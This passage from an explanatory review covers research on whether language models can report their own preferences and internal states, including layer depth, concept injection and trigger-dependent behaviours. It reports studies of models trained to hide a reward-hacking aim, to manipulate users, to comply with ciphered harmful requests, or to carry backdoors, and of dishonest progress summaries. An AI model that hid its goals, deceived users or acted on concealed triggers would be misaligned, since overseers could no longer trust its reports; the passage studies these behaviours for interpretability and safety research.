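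In one experiment, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, and researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model evidently had a second representation of the language, which was enough for writing but did not determine its report. A preference might be split in the same way, so being at the right depth would not guarantee that the model can report it.

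What a model can do with a concept also seems to depend on where in the readable range the concept sits. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France without naming it. Removing the France direction between 75% and 92% of the way up the layers made the model less likely to name the country, while removing it between 38% and 54% barely affected naming. But when the task was to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe, removing it at the earlier layers made the model about five times as likely to say France by mistake. Naming a concept seems to require it only in late layers, while using it for a further step requires it sooner. If a preference appears only in late layers, the model might therefore be able to name the most important attribute in one word but not rank all five.

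### Ways round the limit

A model that writes out its reasoning can send late results back to the first layer. If a result first appears at layer $p$ of a model with $L$ layers, then after $m$ written tokens it can have passed through as many as

$$(L-p) + mL$$

further layers. For the preference at layer 30 of 32, that is 2 layers with no writing and 322 after ten tokens.

However, a token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, while a residual stream of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Only what the model expresses in words returns to the early layers. For many tasks that is enough. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to work far better than back-patching on two-step questions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say,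 Sonnet's score on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer directly.

A model could use this route to describe a preference at layer 30 if it made some trial choices first. It might write that it would take a quiet room over a cheap one, and a cheap room over a large one, and then read those sentences back as evidence. The description would still fail Lindsey's test of internality, as would any report inferred from a transcript.

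The question can also activate the preference again. Training leaves the preference in the weights, and a new prompt about hotels runs through those weights again. Whether this helps depends on why the preference appeared late. To compare two hotels, a model first has to collect the attributes of both. The weights that favour quiet could be in layer 12 even if the choice between the hotels emerges only at layer 20, and a question about noise might activate them with no hotels to compare. In that case, the layer that matters for a report would be earlier than the layer where the choice emerges. But if those weights are in layer 30, asking again will only produce the preference at layer 30 again.

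Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that a question can make a model represent information in a form it can report. Sonnet can continue a passage with line breaks in about the right places, which requires keeping track of line length. As it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping number directions did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens throughout the passage. The model answered 46, and replacing the directions for the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer to 65. But line length is a property of the text in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a question can make a preference stored in the weights reportable.

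### Reading a preference as one's own

Even where later layers can read a preference, the model may treat it as a fact about hotels. Lindsey requires the model to treat the preference as its own. Sonnet used "spider" to count legs, but that alone isn't evidence that it represented itself as thinking about a spider. The lens sometimes showed words such as "thinking" and "focused" alongside the content of a thought, but Gurnee and colleagues say this was not typical.

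They did find that post-training gives these representations more of the assistant's point of view. In one prompt, a user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain had gone. While the post-trained model was still reading the message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous", but at the same word in the base model it showed only "pain", "now" and "feels". The base model already had readable representations, so post-training seems to have changed whose reactions they contain.

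Some of the tests concerned values, but none varied the depth at which training had stored them. In one, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started the model's reply with the option it had rejected, and "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the lens immediately afterwards. It was much weaker in the base model, and also in the post-trained model when the reply contradicted a known fact or another person's stated preference. This suggests that the model distinguishes its own preferences from other people's. Sonnet did not voice the objection, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected. No one had asked it whether it agreed, so its silence does not show that it could not report the conflict.

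Another test used a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide this aim from users. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even to unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem, but never showed them in a comparison model without the hidden aim. Words for the aim were therefore within the readable range, but the model had been trained not to reveal it. So a model's failure to report a disposition doesn't show that the disposition lies too deep to reach.

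The most direct intervention on values tested the opposite direction, whether changing what a model says changes what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on answers based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an earlier part of the transcript showed an agent inventing a software bug. Its average dishonesty score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent in the lens, and removing 176 directions of this kind raised the score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25. In a second test, with instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such directions raised it only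 to 0.23. That removal also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so these directions account for less of the improvement in this test. In both tests, representations that the model had learned to use in describing its principles also affected its behaviour when nobody asked about them.

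## Preferences trained in at different depths and whether the model can report them

To test whether the depth of a preference limits a model's ability to report it, researchers need preferences that the model could not have guessed and has never read about. If a model prefers quiet hotels and says so, it may only be repeating what most people want.

### Random preferences taught through choices

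In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They assigned purchases to 100 characters, such as a flat for Macbeth and a central vacuum system for Jason Bourne. Each character's options always differed on the same five attributes, and a random weight between −100 and 100 set how much each attribute counted and in which direction. They trained the models on 50 choices per character without giving them the weights.

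The researchers then estimated the models' weights from new choices. The estimates correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models similar pairs of options but asked for the five weights instead of a choice, so the models had no earlier choices to infer the weights from. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. When the original models answered the same questions, their reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the accuracy.

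After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This last result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can use general information about what people usually want from a breakfast cereal both to choose for Jean Valjean and to guess the weights behind the choice.

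Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on choices might instead have given the models, as a side effect, a tendency to state weights that match those choices. Distinguishing this from introspection requires access to the model's layers, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-4o. Atkinson and colleagues later ran the experiment on open models.

### One character, from choices to correlation

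In one of their prompts, the model has to imagine that it is Prometheus choosing a hotel. Hotel A is 2.8 miles from the city centre and brand new, with a 458-square-foot room, 4.0 stars and a noise level of 37 decibels. Hotel B is 4.9 miles out and two years old, with a 428-square-foot room, 3.1 stars and a noise level of 46 decibels. Most people would choose A, which is better on every attribute. But suppose the random draw gave Prometheus weights of 55 for distance, 20 for room size, −45 for rating, 100 for noise and −80 for age (these weights are invented). He would then prefer new hotels that are noisy, badly rated and far from the centre.

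A hotel's score is the weighted sum of its attributes, each measured as a fraction of its range:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}.$$

If hotel A differs from hotel B by −0.21, 0.10, 0.30, −0.30 and −0.04 of the five ranges, then

$$U(A) - U(B) = 55(-0.21) + 20(0.10) - 45(0.30) + 100(-0.30) - 80(-0.04) \approx -50,$$

and the training data gives B as the right answer.

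After training, the model makes 16 new choices for Prometheus. A logistic regression predicts the probability of choosing A from the five differences. The inferred weights are its coefficients, rescaled so that the largest is 100. The reported weights are the average of 24 reports. The table shows a possible result in which models make the same choices but give two different reports.

| Attribute | Target weight | Inferred from choices | Faithful report | Common-sense report |
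|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 55 | 30 | 50 | −80 |
| Room size | 20 | −10 | 20 | 30 |
| Guest rating | −45 | −10 | −40 | 70 |
| Noise | 100 | 100 | 70 | −60 |
| Age | −80 | −60 | −30 | −10 |

Decision performance is the correlation between the target and inferred weights, here 0.93. Faithfulness is the correlation between the inferred and reported weights. It is 0.85 for the faithful report and −0.56 for the common-sense report, which describes an ordinary hotel guest. The researchers average both measures over many characters. Since the target weights are random, a model that always reported ordinary tastes should average about zero on faithfulness.

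Correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the weights. Adding 50 to every number in the faithful report would not change its score, even though the report would then describe Prometheus as liking good ratings and old buildings.

### Reports lag behind choices

Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters on every layer of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to make the trained choices, with decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest model gave reports that were somewhat faithful to their choices, presumably because common sense shaped both. Training changed the choices, but the reports didn't change enough to match. Only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover its earlier faithfulness.

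With better training settings, that model recovered fully. Between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, its decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92 and the faithfulness of its reports rose from 0.25 to 0.83, although it had never trained on a report. Its choices improved far too little to explain the change in its reports. However, the researchers had picked these settings from 15 random combinations partly because they led to faithful reports. The run therefore shows that training on choices can produce faithful reports, but not how often it does.

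To find where the preferences were, the researchers removed the adapters one layer at a time, first from the bottom of the network up and then from the top down. In each direction, they noted the layer where about half of the adapters' effect was gone. This layer was 5 to 6 layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint, out of 64. They think this suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers, as their hypothesis predicts. But the faithful checkpoint had also trained three times as long, and longer training could have separately affected the preferences' depth and the model's reports. The researchers say they cannot explain why the preferences move.

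Gemma-4, a family of open models from Google, gave a partly similar result. Across 15 training configurations on a small model and one with 31 billion parameters, only runs on the larger model reached both decision performance of at least 0.9 and faithfulness of at least 0.8. Every other run with decision performance that high had faithfulness of 0.3 or lower. The faithful adapter that the researchers examined again had its preferences in earlier layers. In Gemma-4, though, faithfulness either rose along with decision performance or stayed low throughout, so the delay seen in Qwen3 is not a general feature of this kind of training.

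They also tested the Qwen3-32B checkpoints with written reasoning switched on, though training had never used it. Faithfulness then stayed fairly high throughout, without the early collapse. This fits the idea that written reasoning carries results from late layers back to the early ones. But the reasoning could also have pulled both choices and reports back towards common sense, in which case they would agree even if the model had described nothing it learned in training. The result comes from a single run, without error estimates.

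### Confining a preference to early or late layers

Atkinson and colleagues did not control the depth in any of these comparisons, but they did in Qwen3-14B, which could not report its preferences faithfully after training on all 40 layers. They trained new adapters on only its first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers. With 10 or more layers, the model still learned the choices, reaching decision performance of at least 0.75. Its reports were markedly more faithful when the adapters covered the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they extended further up.

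Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, and that alone might produce simpler solutions that carry over better to the model's reports. To test this, the researchers froze the early layers instead. Adapters on only the last 20, 15, 10 or 5 layers gave faithfulness of about zero, and adapters on the last 35, 30 or 25 layers gave negative values. The first 20 layers have as many trainable parameters as the last 20, and the same is true for 15 and 10, so the number of parameters cannot explain the difference.

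This is the best evidence that depth matters, because the experimenters varied the depth and kept the task the same. But leaving early layers trainable is not enough for accurate reports. With only the first 5 layers frozen, training could still have stored the preferences in layers 6 to 20, yet the reports were worse than random. Training seems to rely on this model's late layers when they are available.

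Adapters at different depths may also learn different things. A late adapter is close to the output, so it can learn to favour "A" or "B" almost directly, using little more than the difference between the two hotels' scores. An early adapter's effect has to pass through many frozen layers, which may force the adapter to change something more general, such as how the model represents Prometheus's attitude to noise. The reports would then improve because the early layers store something easier to describe, and not only because the reporting layers can access it. Inserting the same representation at different depths could separate these explanations.

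The negative scores are harder to explain. The fully trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had clearly negative faithfulness, meaning that they tended to overstate the factors that had little influence on their choices and understate those that had a lot. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the 14-billion-parameter model with adapters on only its last layers scored about zero on what appears to be the same sample of 32 characters. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the 14-billion-parameter model holds both early representations that support faithful reports and late ones that don't, while the smaller models hold only the late kind. This could explain why reports would be unrelated to the choices, but not why they would tend to contradict them.

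### Do choices and reports use the same weights?

A faithful report might still come from a separate copy of the preference, rather than the one that drives the model's choices. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues froze an earlier, unfaithful checkpoint of Qwen3-32B and a later, faithful one, then trained small adapters on each, one per new character. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported faithfully.

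They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to each task. They turned the adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps and measured how far the model's predictions were from those at full strength. If $\delta_s^{(k)}$ is what part $s$ of the adapter computes at step $k$, and $g_s^{(k)}$ is the gradient of that distance with respect to the part's scaled contribution, the score is

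$$a_s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_s^{(k)} \odot g_s^{(k)}, \qquad K = 7,$$

summed over tokens, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Using several gradients reduces the error that a single gradient makes when the effect is not linear. This matters here, because with one to three steps the two groups of models differed much less than with four or more.

The contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 of 64 in both groups. The contributions to choices peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models and at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. One would expect this if reports use whatever information is in the residual stream by about layer 38, and the unfaithful models work out their preferences too late for reports to use them. Layer 49 is within the range where Gurnee and colleagues could decode words from Claude's activations, but it may leave too few layers for the several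 steps that rating five attributes probably takes.

The researchers also joined all the scores for a task into one long vector and computed the cosine similarity between the vector for choices and the vector for reports. This attribution similarity averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. Nobody has to read the reports to compute it, so researchers could in principle apply it to claims that nobody can check.

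These scores are estimates, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few and tested the model on the other task. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect. This is causal evidence that the faithful models use many of the same weights for choices and reports.

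Whether the sharing makes the reports faithful is less certain. All 32 faithful adapters are built on one checkpoint and all 32 unfaithful ones on another, so anything else that changed between checkpoints 1000 and 3000 could have contributed to the gap. The researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint. Reports there tended to be more faithful for characters with higher attribution similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. They call this "a sign of life" rather than a finding that stands on its own.

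The measure also cannot reliably classify a single model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as good evidence of faithfulness but a low score as weak evidence against it. A faithful model with a low score might be giving ungrounded reports. They also stress that the preferences they studied are linear, have only five attributes and are stored in adapters. Preferences that a company trains into all of a model's weights may behave differently.

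### One vector for a behaviour and its description

Models can also describe much broader habits that nobody trained them to describe. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The models described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training data contained no such descriptions. Other models, trained to write insecure code or to manipulate a user into saying a secret word, could also describe aspects of these habits.

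Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how small a change is enough to produce such descriptions. They trained an adapter of rank 1 on part of the MLP in a single layer. At rank 1, $B$ is one column and $A$ is one row, so that

$$BAx = (A \cdot x)\,B.$$

The adapter can therefore only add positive or negative multiples of one vector. The table compares the share of answers that described the trained behaviour under this adapter and under a much larger one on all layers.

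| Behaviour and model | Layer of the rank-1 adapter | Rank 1, one layer | High rank, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices, Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Secret word "ring", Gemma-2-27B | 16 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Secret word "spring", Gemma-2-27B | 16 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

All three layers are in the lower half of their networks, which fits the idea that early storage helps reporting. But Bozoukov and colleagues list only the best layer for each behaviour, so the table doesn't show that later layers would have failed.

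In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared layers in Gemma 3 12B. For risky and safe choices, an adapter on a single layer between about 20 and 30 worked as well as adapters on all layers, with the best result near layer 22, just below the middle. The best layer depended on what the model had to report. In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and had to describe the function. For $f(x) = 3x + 2$, layer 2 was best and late layers did poorly. Training all layers produced almost no correct descriptions, just as in Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single layer does better because it overfits less. Atkinson and colleagues could rule out the number of parameters as the explanation in their own experiment, but nobody has run the matching control for this one.

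Wang and colleagues also examined the vectors that a trained adapter adds to the network, using 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line, so the adapter worked much like a constant steering vector. In a model trained to play safe, the words closest to that vector included "cautious" and terms for lowering or reducing in several languages. Training a steering vector directly, without an adapter, also produced models that made choices in line with their training and described themselves accordingly.

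One proposed explanation is that the base model already represents a concept such as risk and uses it for many purposes. Training on risky choices produces a vector that strengthens this concept, and the model then both takes risks and describes itself as risky. The choice and the report would share a cause, but no part of the network would have to examine how the model chooses.

Lindsey takes the same experiments as evidence that models' awareness of their tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. That is possible, but a model could answer some of the test questions without introspection. For example, Bozoukov and colleagues asked for a one-word answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that strengthens the concept of risk would make "risk" a more likely answer even if the model had no representation of its own choices. Asking the model what a cautious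 stranger would prefer might help distinguish these explanations. If that answer also moved towards risk, the vector would be changing more than the model's view of itself.

A single vector can still include a separate, memorised self-description, because it can be the sum of one part that changes the model's choices and another that changes its statements about itself. But the training rewarded only choices, so nothing in it directly favoured adding the second part unless the two were already connected in the base model. This makes it more likely that the model learned one shared concept than two separate things, though both are possible.

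Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to a domain, because the vectors for risky choices and for insecure code were nearly unrelated (cosines between −0.27 and 0.19) and vectors from one domain hardly produced self-descriptions in the other. But vectors for different habits should differ even if one general mechanism reads them all, because each vector supplies the content to be reported. The experiment therefore can't show whether such a mechanism exists.

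A constant vector also cannot explain the experiments with fictional characters. The same model has to choose noisy hotels as Prometheus and perhaps avoid them as another character, so its adapters must respond to the name in the prompt. The closest equivalent to a constant vector is a stored fact, such as "Prometheus likes noisy hotels", that the model uses both to choose for him and to answer questions. The report would then be faithful and grounded, because changing the fact would change both the choices and the report. But it would not involve the second, monitoring process that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel require. The question in the prompt is how heavily "you" weighted each attribute, but the answer could be knowledge about Prometheus rather than about the model.

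### Behaviours that depend on a trigger

Models describe their own behaviour much less accurately when they behave unusually only in response to a trigger, such as a rare string or a particular topic. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger was present. The trained model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that its behaviour depended on a trigger.

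Part of the reason may be that a general question doesn't contain the trigger, so the activations behind the behaviour never arise for later layers to read. Wang and colleagues found some preliminary evidence of how the trigger works. Adding a steering vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to create the trigger-dependent behaviour. The vector seemed to make attention heads attend to the trigger and pick up information from it that pushed the model towards risk. When the researchers restored the base model's attention queries (the vectors that determine what a head attends to), the trigger stopped working. In this case the vector mainly encodes what to attend to, so the heads can't pick up that information when the trigger is absent.

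Models are even worse at naming the trigger for a backdoor, a deliberately hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) studied five kinds of backdoor. After supervised fine-tuning, the models scored at most 0.008 out of 1 when asked to state their triggers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for proposing triggers that set off the behaviour, raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1.00. This doesn't show that the models already had access to their triggers, because they could learn from the rewards which guesses worked.

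Models also learn to respond to a trigger without learning to write it, because fine-tuning usually trains them only on the assistant's side of the conversation. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found this in models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Their method trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours, so that adding it to a new model makes that model describe its own behaviour. With the adapter, models often reported that they had stopped refusing harmful requests, but they never mentioned the cipher, whose name had appeared only in users' messages.

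The same method shows that models contain much of this information but don't report it by default. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described their trained behaviours less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. With the adapter, the rate increased with model size, from 37.7% in the smallest to 77.3% in the largest. Since the adapter learned to give reports, these higher rates don't measure what a model can report without it.

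If reports fail because the behaviour is inactive when someone asks about it, keeping it active should help. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried this in Qwen3-14B. They subtracted the model's average activations on neutral prompts from those on its fine-tuning data to get a direction for the learned behaviour at each layer. They trained a reporting adapter that keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also stops the model from performing the behaviour, such as answering in French, when it should describe it.

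Across seven hidden behaviours and one control, at least one of the model's five answers correctly described the behaviour for 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues. In a model trained to switch to French after a special token, rotating the behaviour directions at random reduced correct reports to zero, so the reports depended on the particular direction. They also depended on how well the model had learned the behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained separate reporting adapters for five checkpoints of this model. Reports succeeded for at most 8% of questions while the trigger had little effect, and for more than half once it worked reliably. Even then, the models described the behaviour but not its trigger, and often gave a false one.

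These results support the explanation that the behaviour is normally inactive when someone asks about it. They are weaker evidence of introspection, because the researchers found the relevant state themselves and trained the adapter to maintain it.

One of their checks tested whether the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues failed on some models because training had changed only the first 31 of 40 layers. Retraining those models on all 40 layers didn't help. For a behaviour that inserts French phrases, the success rate fell from 10% to 4%, while a model trained with a lower rank and a smaller scaling factor reached 100%. How strongly training changes the weights may therefore matter as much to a reporting adapter as which layers it changes. But this result is little evidence against the depth hypothesis, because in the experiments of Atkinson and colleagues on the same 40-layer model, reports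 were already much less faithful once training extended past layer 20, and both the 31-layer and 40-layer versions went well beyond that.

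## Detecting injected concepts, and how safety training changes the report

Training a preference with adapters at a different depth may also change what the model learns. Concept injection gives researchers more direct control. Without changing the weights, they add a vector for a known concept to the residual stream at a chosen layer and ask the model whether it notices anything. They can check the answer because they know what they added and where.

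### Injecting a concept

Lindsey introduced the method in experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread" at layer $\ell$, one records the activations just before the model answers the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for the same request with other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_\ell(\text{bread}) - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} h_\ell(w).$$

The injection then replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v_{\text{bread}}$, where $\alpha$ sets its strength.

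Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. They then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. They apply the vector from just before this question until the end of the answer. A trial counts as a success only if the answer is coherent and claims a detection before naming the concept. The claim must come first because a model could otherwise write "bread" for no apparent reason and then infer from that word that someone had interfered.

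At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one in 100 trials. After an injection of "ocean", a model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm, so the concept affected its output even though the model didn't report it. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the response. With "dust", for example, the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one.

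Lindsey checked whether an injection simply makes Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes, and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Opus 4.1 might also have claimed a detection as an excuse to talk about the concept, but it still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept it liked if it had detected nothing.

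### Noticing and naming at different depths

In Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply for injections about two thirds of the way through the network. After injections in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising it as injected, or recognised it only after writing the word. Lindsey computed each vector at the layer where it was injected, so the peak may occur because that layer represents concepts well or because later layers can more easily detect concepts injected there.

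Other self-reports depend on other layers. In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but tended to accept it as intended if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into the model's activations from before the word. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts.

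In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model notices an injected concept separately from whether it can name it. They worked mainly with Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, and used 500 concepts. To test naming alone, they began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a concept, then let the model fill in which one. Detection peaked when concepts were injected in the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the late layers. The model most often did both when the injection was at layer 37, about 60% of the way through the model.

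Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar split in Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers. They injected 821 concepts at layers 20 to 90. The model claimed detection most often for injections at layer 30 (53.9% of coherent answers) and named the concept correctly most often at layer 70 (13.9%). But in Llama 3.1 405B, both rates were highest at layer 30 (31.7% and 12.9%).

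Naming an injected concept may need few layers after the injection, because a "bread" vector added close to the output already makes the word "bread" more likely. Detecting the injection takes more computation, because the model has to identify that the concept does not fit the conversation and then use that result to answer "yes".

The best layer for detection also depends heavily on the experiment. Singh and colleagues searched for the injection layer and strength that gave the most accurate answers. The best layer was 8 in the same Gemma model, 4 in Qwen3-32B and 2 in Llama-3.1-70B. They used different prompts and, except in Gemma, stopped injecting the concept before the answer began. These peaks are therefore poor evidence that introspection has a fixed place in a network.

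An early injection leaves more layers to process the concept, but its traces can fade or become harder to read on the way. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers altered one of five sentences with an injection at layer 2 of a 32-layer model. They then checked whether each attention head's attention rose most at the altered sentence, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. Every head in layer 3 passed this test on every trial, but the average pass rate fell to 68% by layer 8 and to 37% in layers 20 to 31. Later layers may still carry the information in a form that the test misses.

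### How the model gets from "no" to "yes"

To find which parts of Gemma detect injected concepts, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. When they copied outputs from an injected run into a normal run, this MLP was also the only component that clearly raised claims of detection. Replacing whole attention layers had little effect.

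They used transcoders to see what the MLPs compute. A transcoder is a network that reproduces an MLP's output as a sum of many features, each of which ideally responds to one thing. They ranked the features by how strongly each pushed the answer towards "No" rather than "Yes". The top 200, which they call gates, tend to be most active when there is no injection. A typical gate becomes less active as an injection gets stronger, even when the vector points in the opposite direction.

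When the researchers set these gates back to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their injected levels without an injection produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. Naming depended on the gates much less and fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no clear effect on detection. So an injection mostly produces a "yes" by suppressing the model's usual "no".

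Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, turn the gates off. Some respond to specific concepts, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of topic. Each contributes little, but resetting all the carriers of the top-ranked gate roughly doubled that gate's activity during an injection.

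This mechanism does set a depth limit for one kind of self-report. Layer 45's MLP was the most important for detection whether the concept was injected at layer 29 or layer 37. A concept injected above layer 45 cannot influence that MLP while the model processes the same token, but it can still influence the next word, so the model could write "bread" without having detected an injection.

The mechanism is also more complicated than a single direction that makes the model say yes. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two concept vectors triggered detection whichever vector was subtracted from the other. If there were only one such direction, at most one of the two differences could trigger detection, because they point in opposite directions. Macar and colleagues also ruled out vector length as an explanation.

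### What preference training adds

Lindsey found that base versions of Claude could not tell injected trials from normal ones, because they often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. Macar and colleagues traced when this changed in OLMo-3.1-32B, which has a public checkpoint from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still made many false claims. After DPO, false claims fell to about zero and the model detected some of the injections.

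They then trained adapters on the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, using 5,000 preference pairs, to see which part of DPO was responsible. The table gives the rate of claimed detections with an injection minus the rate without one. A negative number means the model claimed detection more often when nothing was injected.

| Model or further training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Developers' supervised fine-tuned checkpoint | −11.5 |
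| Developers' DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint plus DPO | +14.4 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint plus more fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint plus DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint plus DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Base model plus DPO | +8.4 |

Training on good answers alone did not help, so the ability to detect injected concepts seems to depend on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. The subject of the answers mattered much less. Training on pairs from any one domain produced some ability, and leaving out any one domain did not remove it. Macar and colleagues do not know why ordinary preference pairs have this effect.

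Gemma's base version claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The post-trained version, at the same injection strength, still claimed a detection in about 39% of injected trials but never in normal ones. Post-training therefore removed the false claims without making true ones more frequent. It seems to have given the model a default "no" that an injection can switch off. The gates fit this account, because they respond much more weakly to injections in the base model.

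### Refusal training and the threshold for saying yes

Post-training can also make a model too reluctant to report. Safety-trained models often deny having thoughts or internal states, and Macar and colleagues suspected that refusal training had taught Gemma to deny injections as well. When they neutralised its refusal behaviour, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. These figures come from a weaker injection than the one that produced the 39% above. The rate at which Gemma both detected and correctly named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

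The original model may have had the same information and simply needed more of it before saying yes. A standard model of yes-or-no judgements can test whether the numbers allow this. Suppose the network computes a noisy score for how disturbed its activations are, and claims a detection when the score passes a threshold. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large with and without an injection, the injection raises the average score by

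$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{detection rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false positive rate})$$

standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With refusal neutralised, $d$ is $0.35 + 1.45$, or about 1.8. A model with the same $d$ and a threshold strict enough to allow only 10.8% detection would make false claims about 0.1% of the time. In a test of a few hundred trials, that would often look like zero.

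The increase is therefore roughly what a lower threshold alone would produce. But a measured rate of zero fits many values of $d$, so neutralising refusal might also have changed what the model could detect. Macar and colleagues found some sign of this. The gates still responded in the altered model, but some evidence carriers predicted detection less well, so the model may have started using other signals.

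A second intervention left refusal in place. The researchers added a single vector to the output of one MLP, whether or not a concept was injected, and trained it on correct answers for 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, at the best layer, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives. It also helped when the concept was injected after the layer where the vector was added. The researchers conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects. Because the training rewarded correct reports, the improvement doesn't show how much the model would report if it were only made more willing, without such training.

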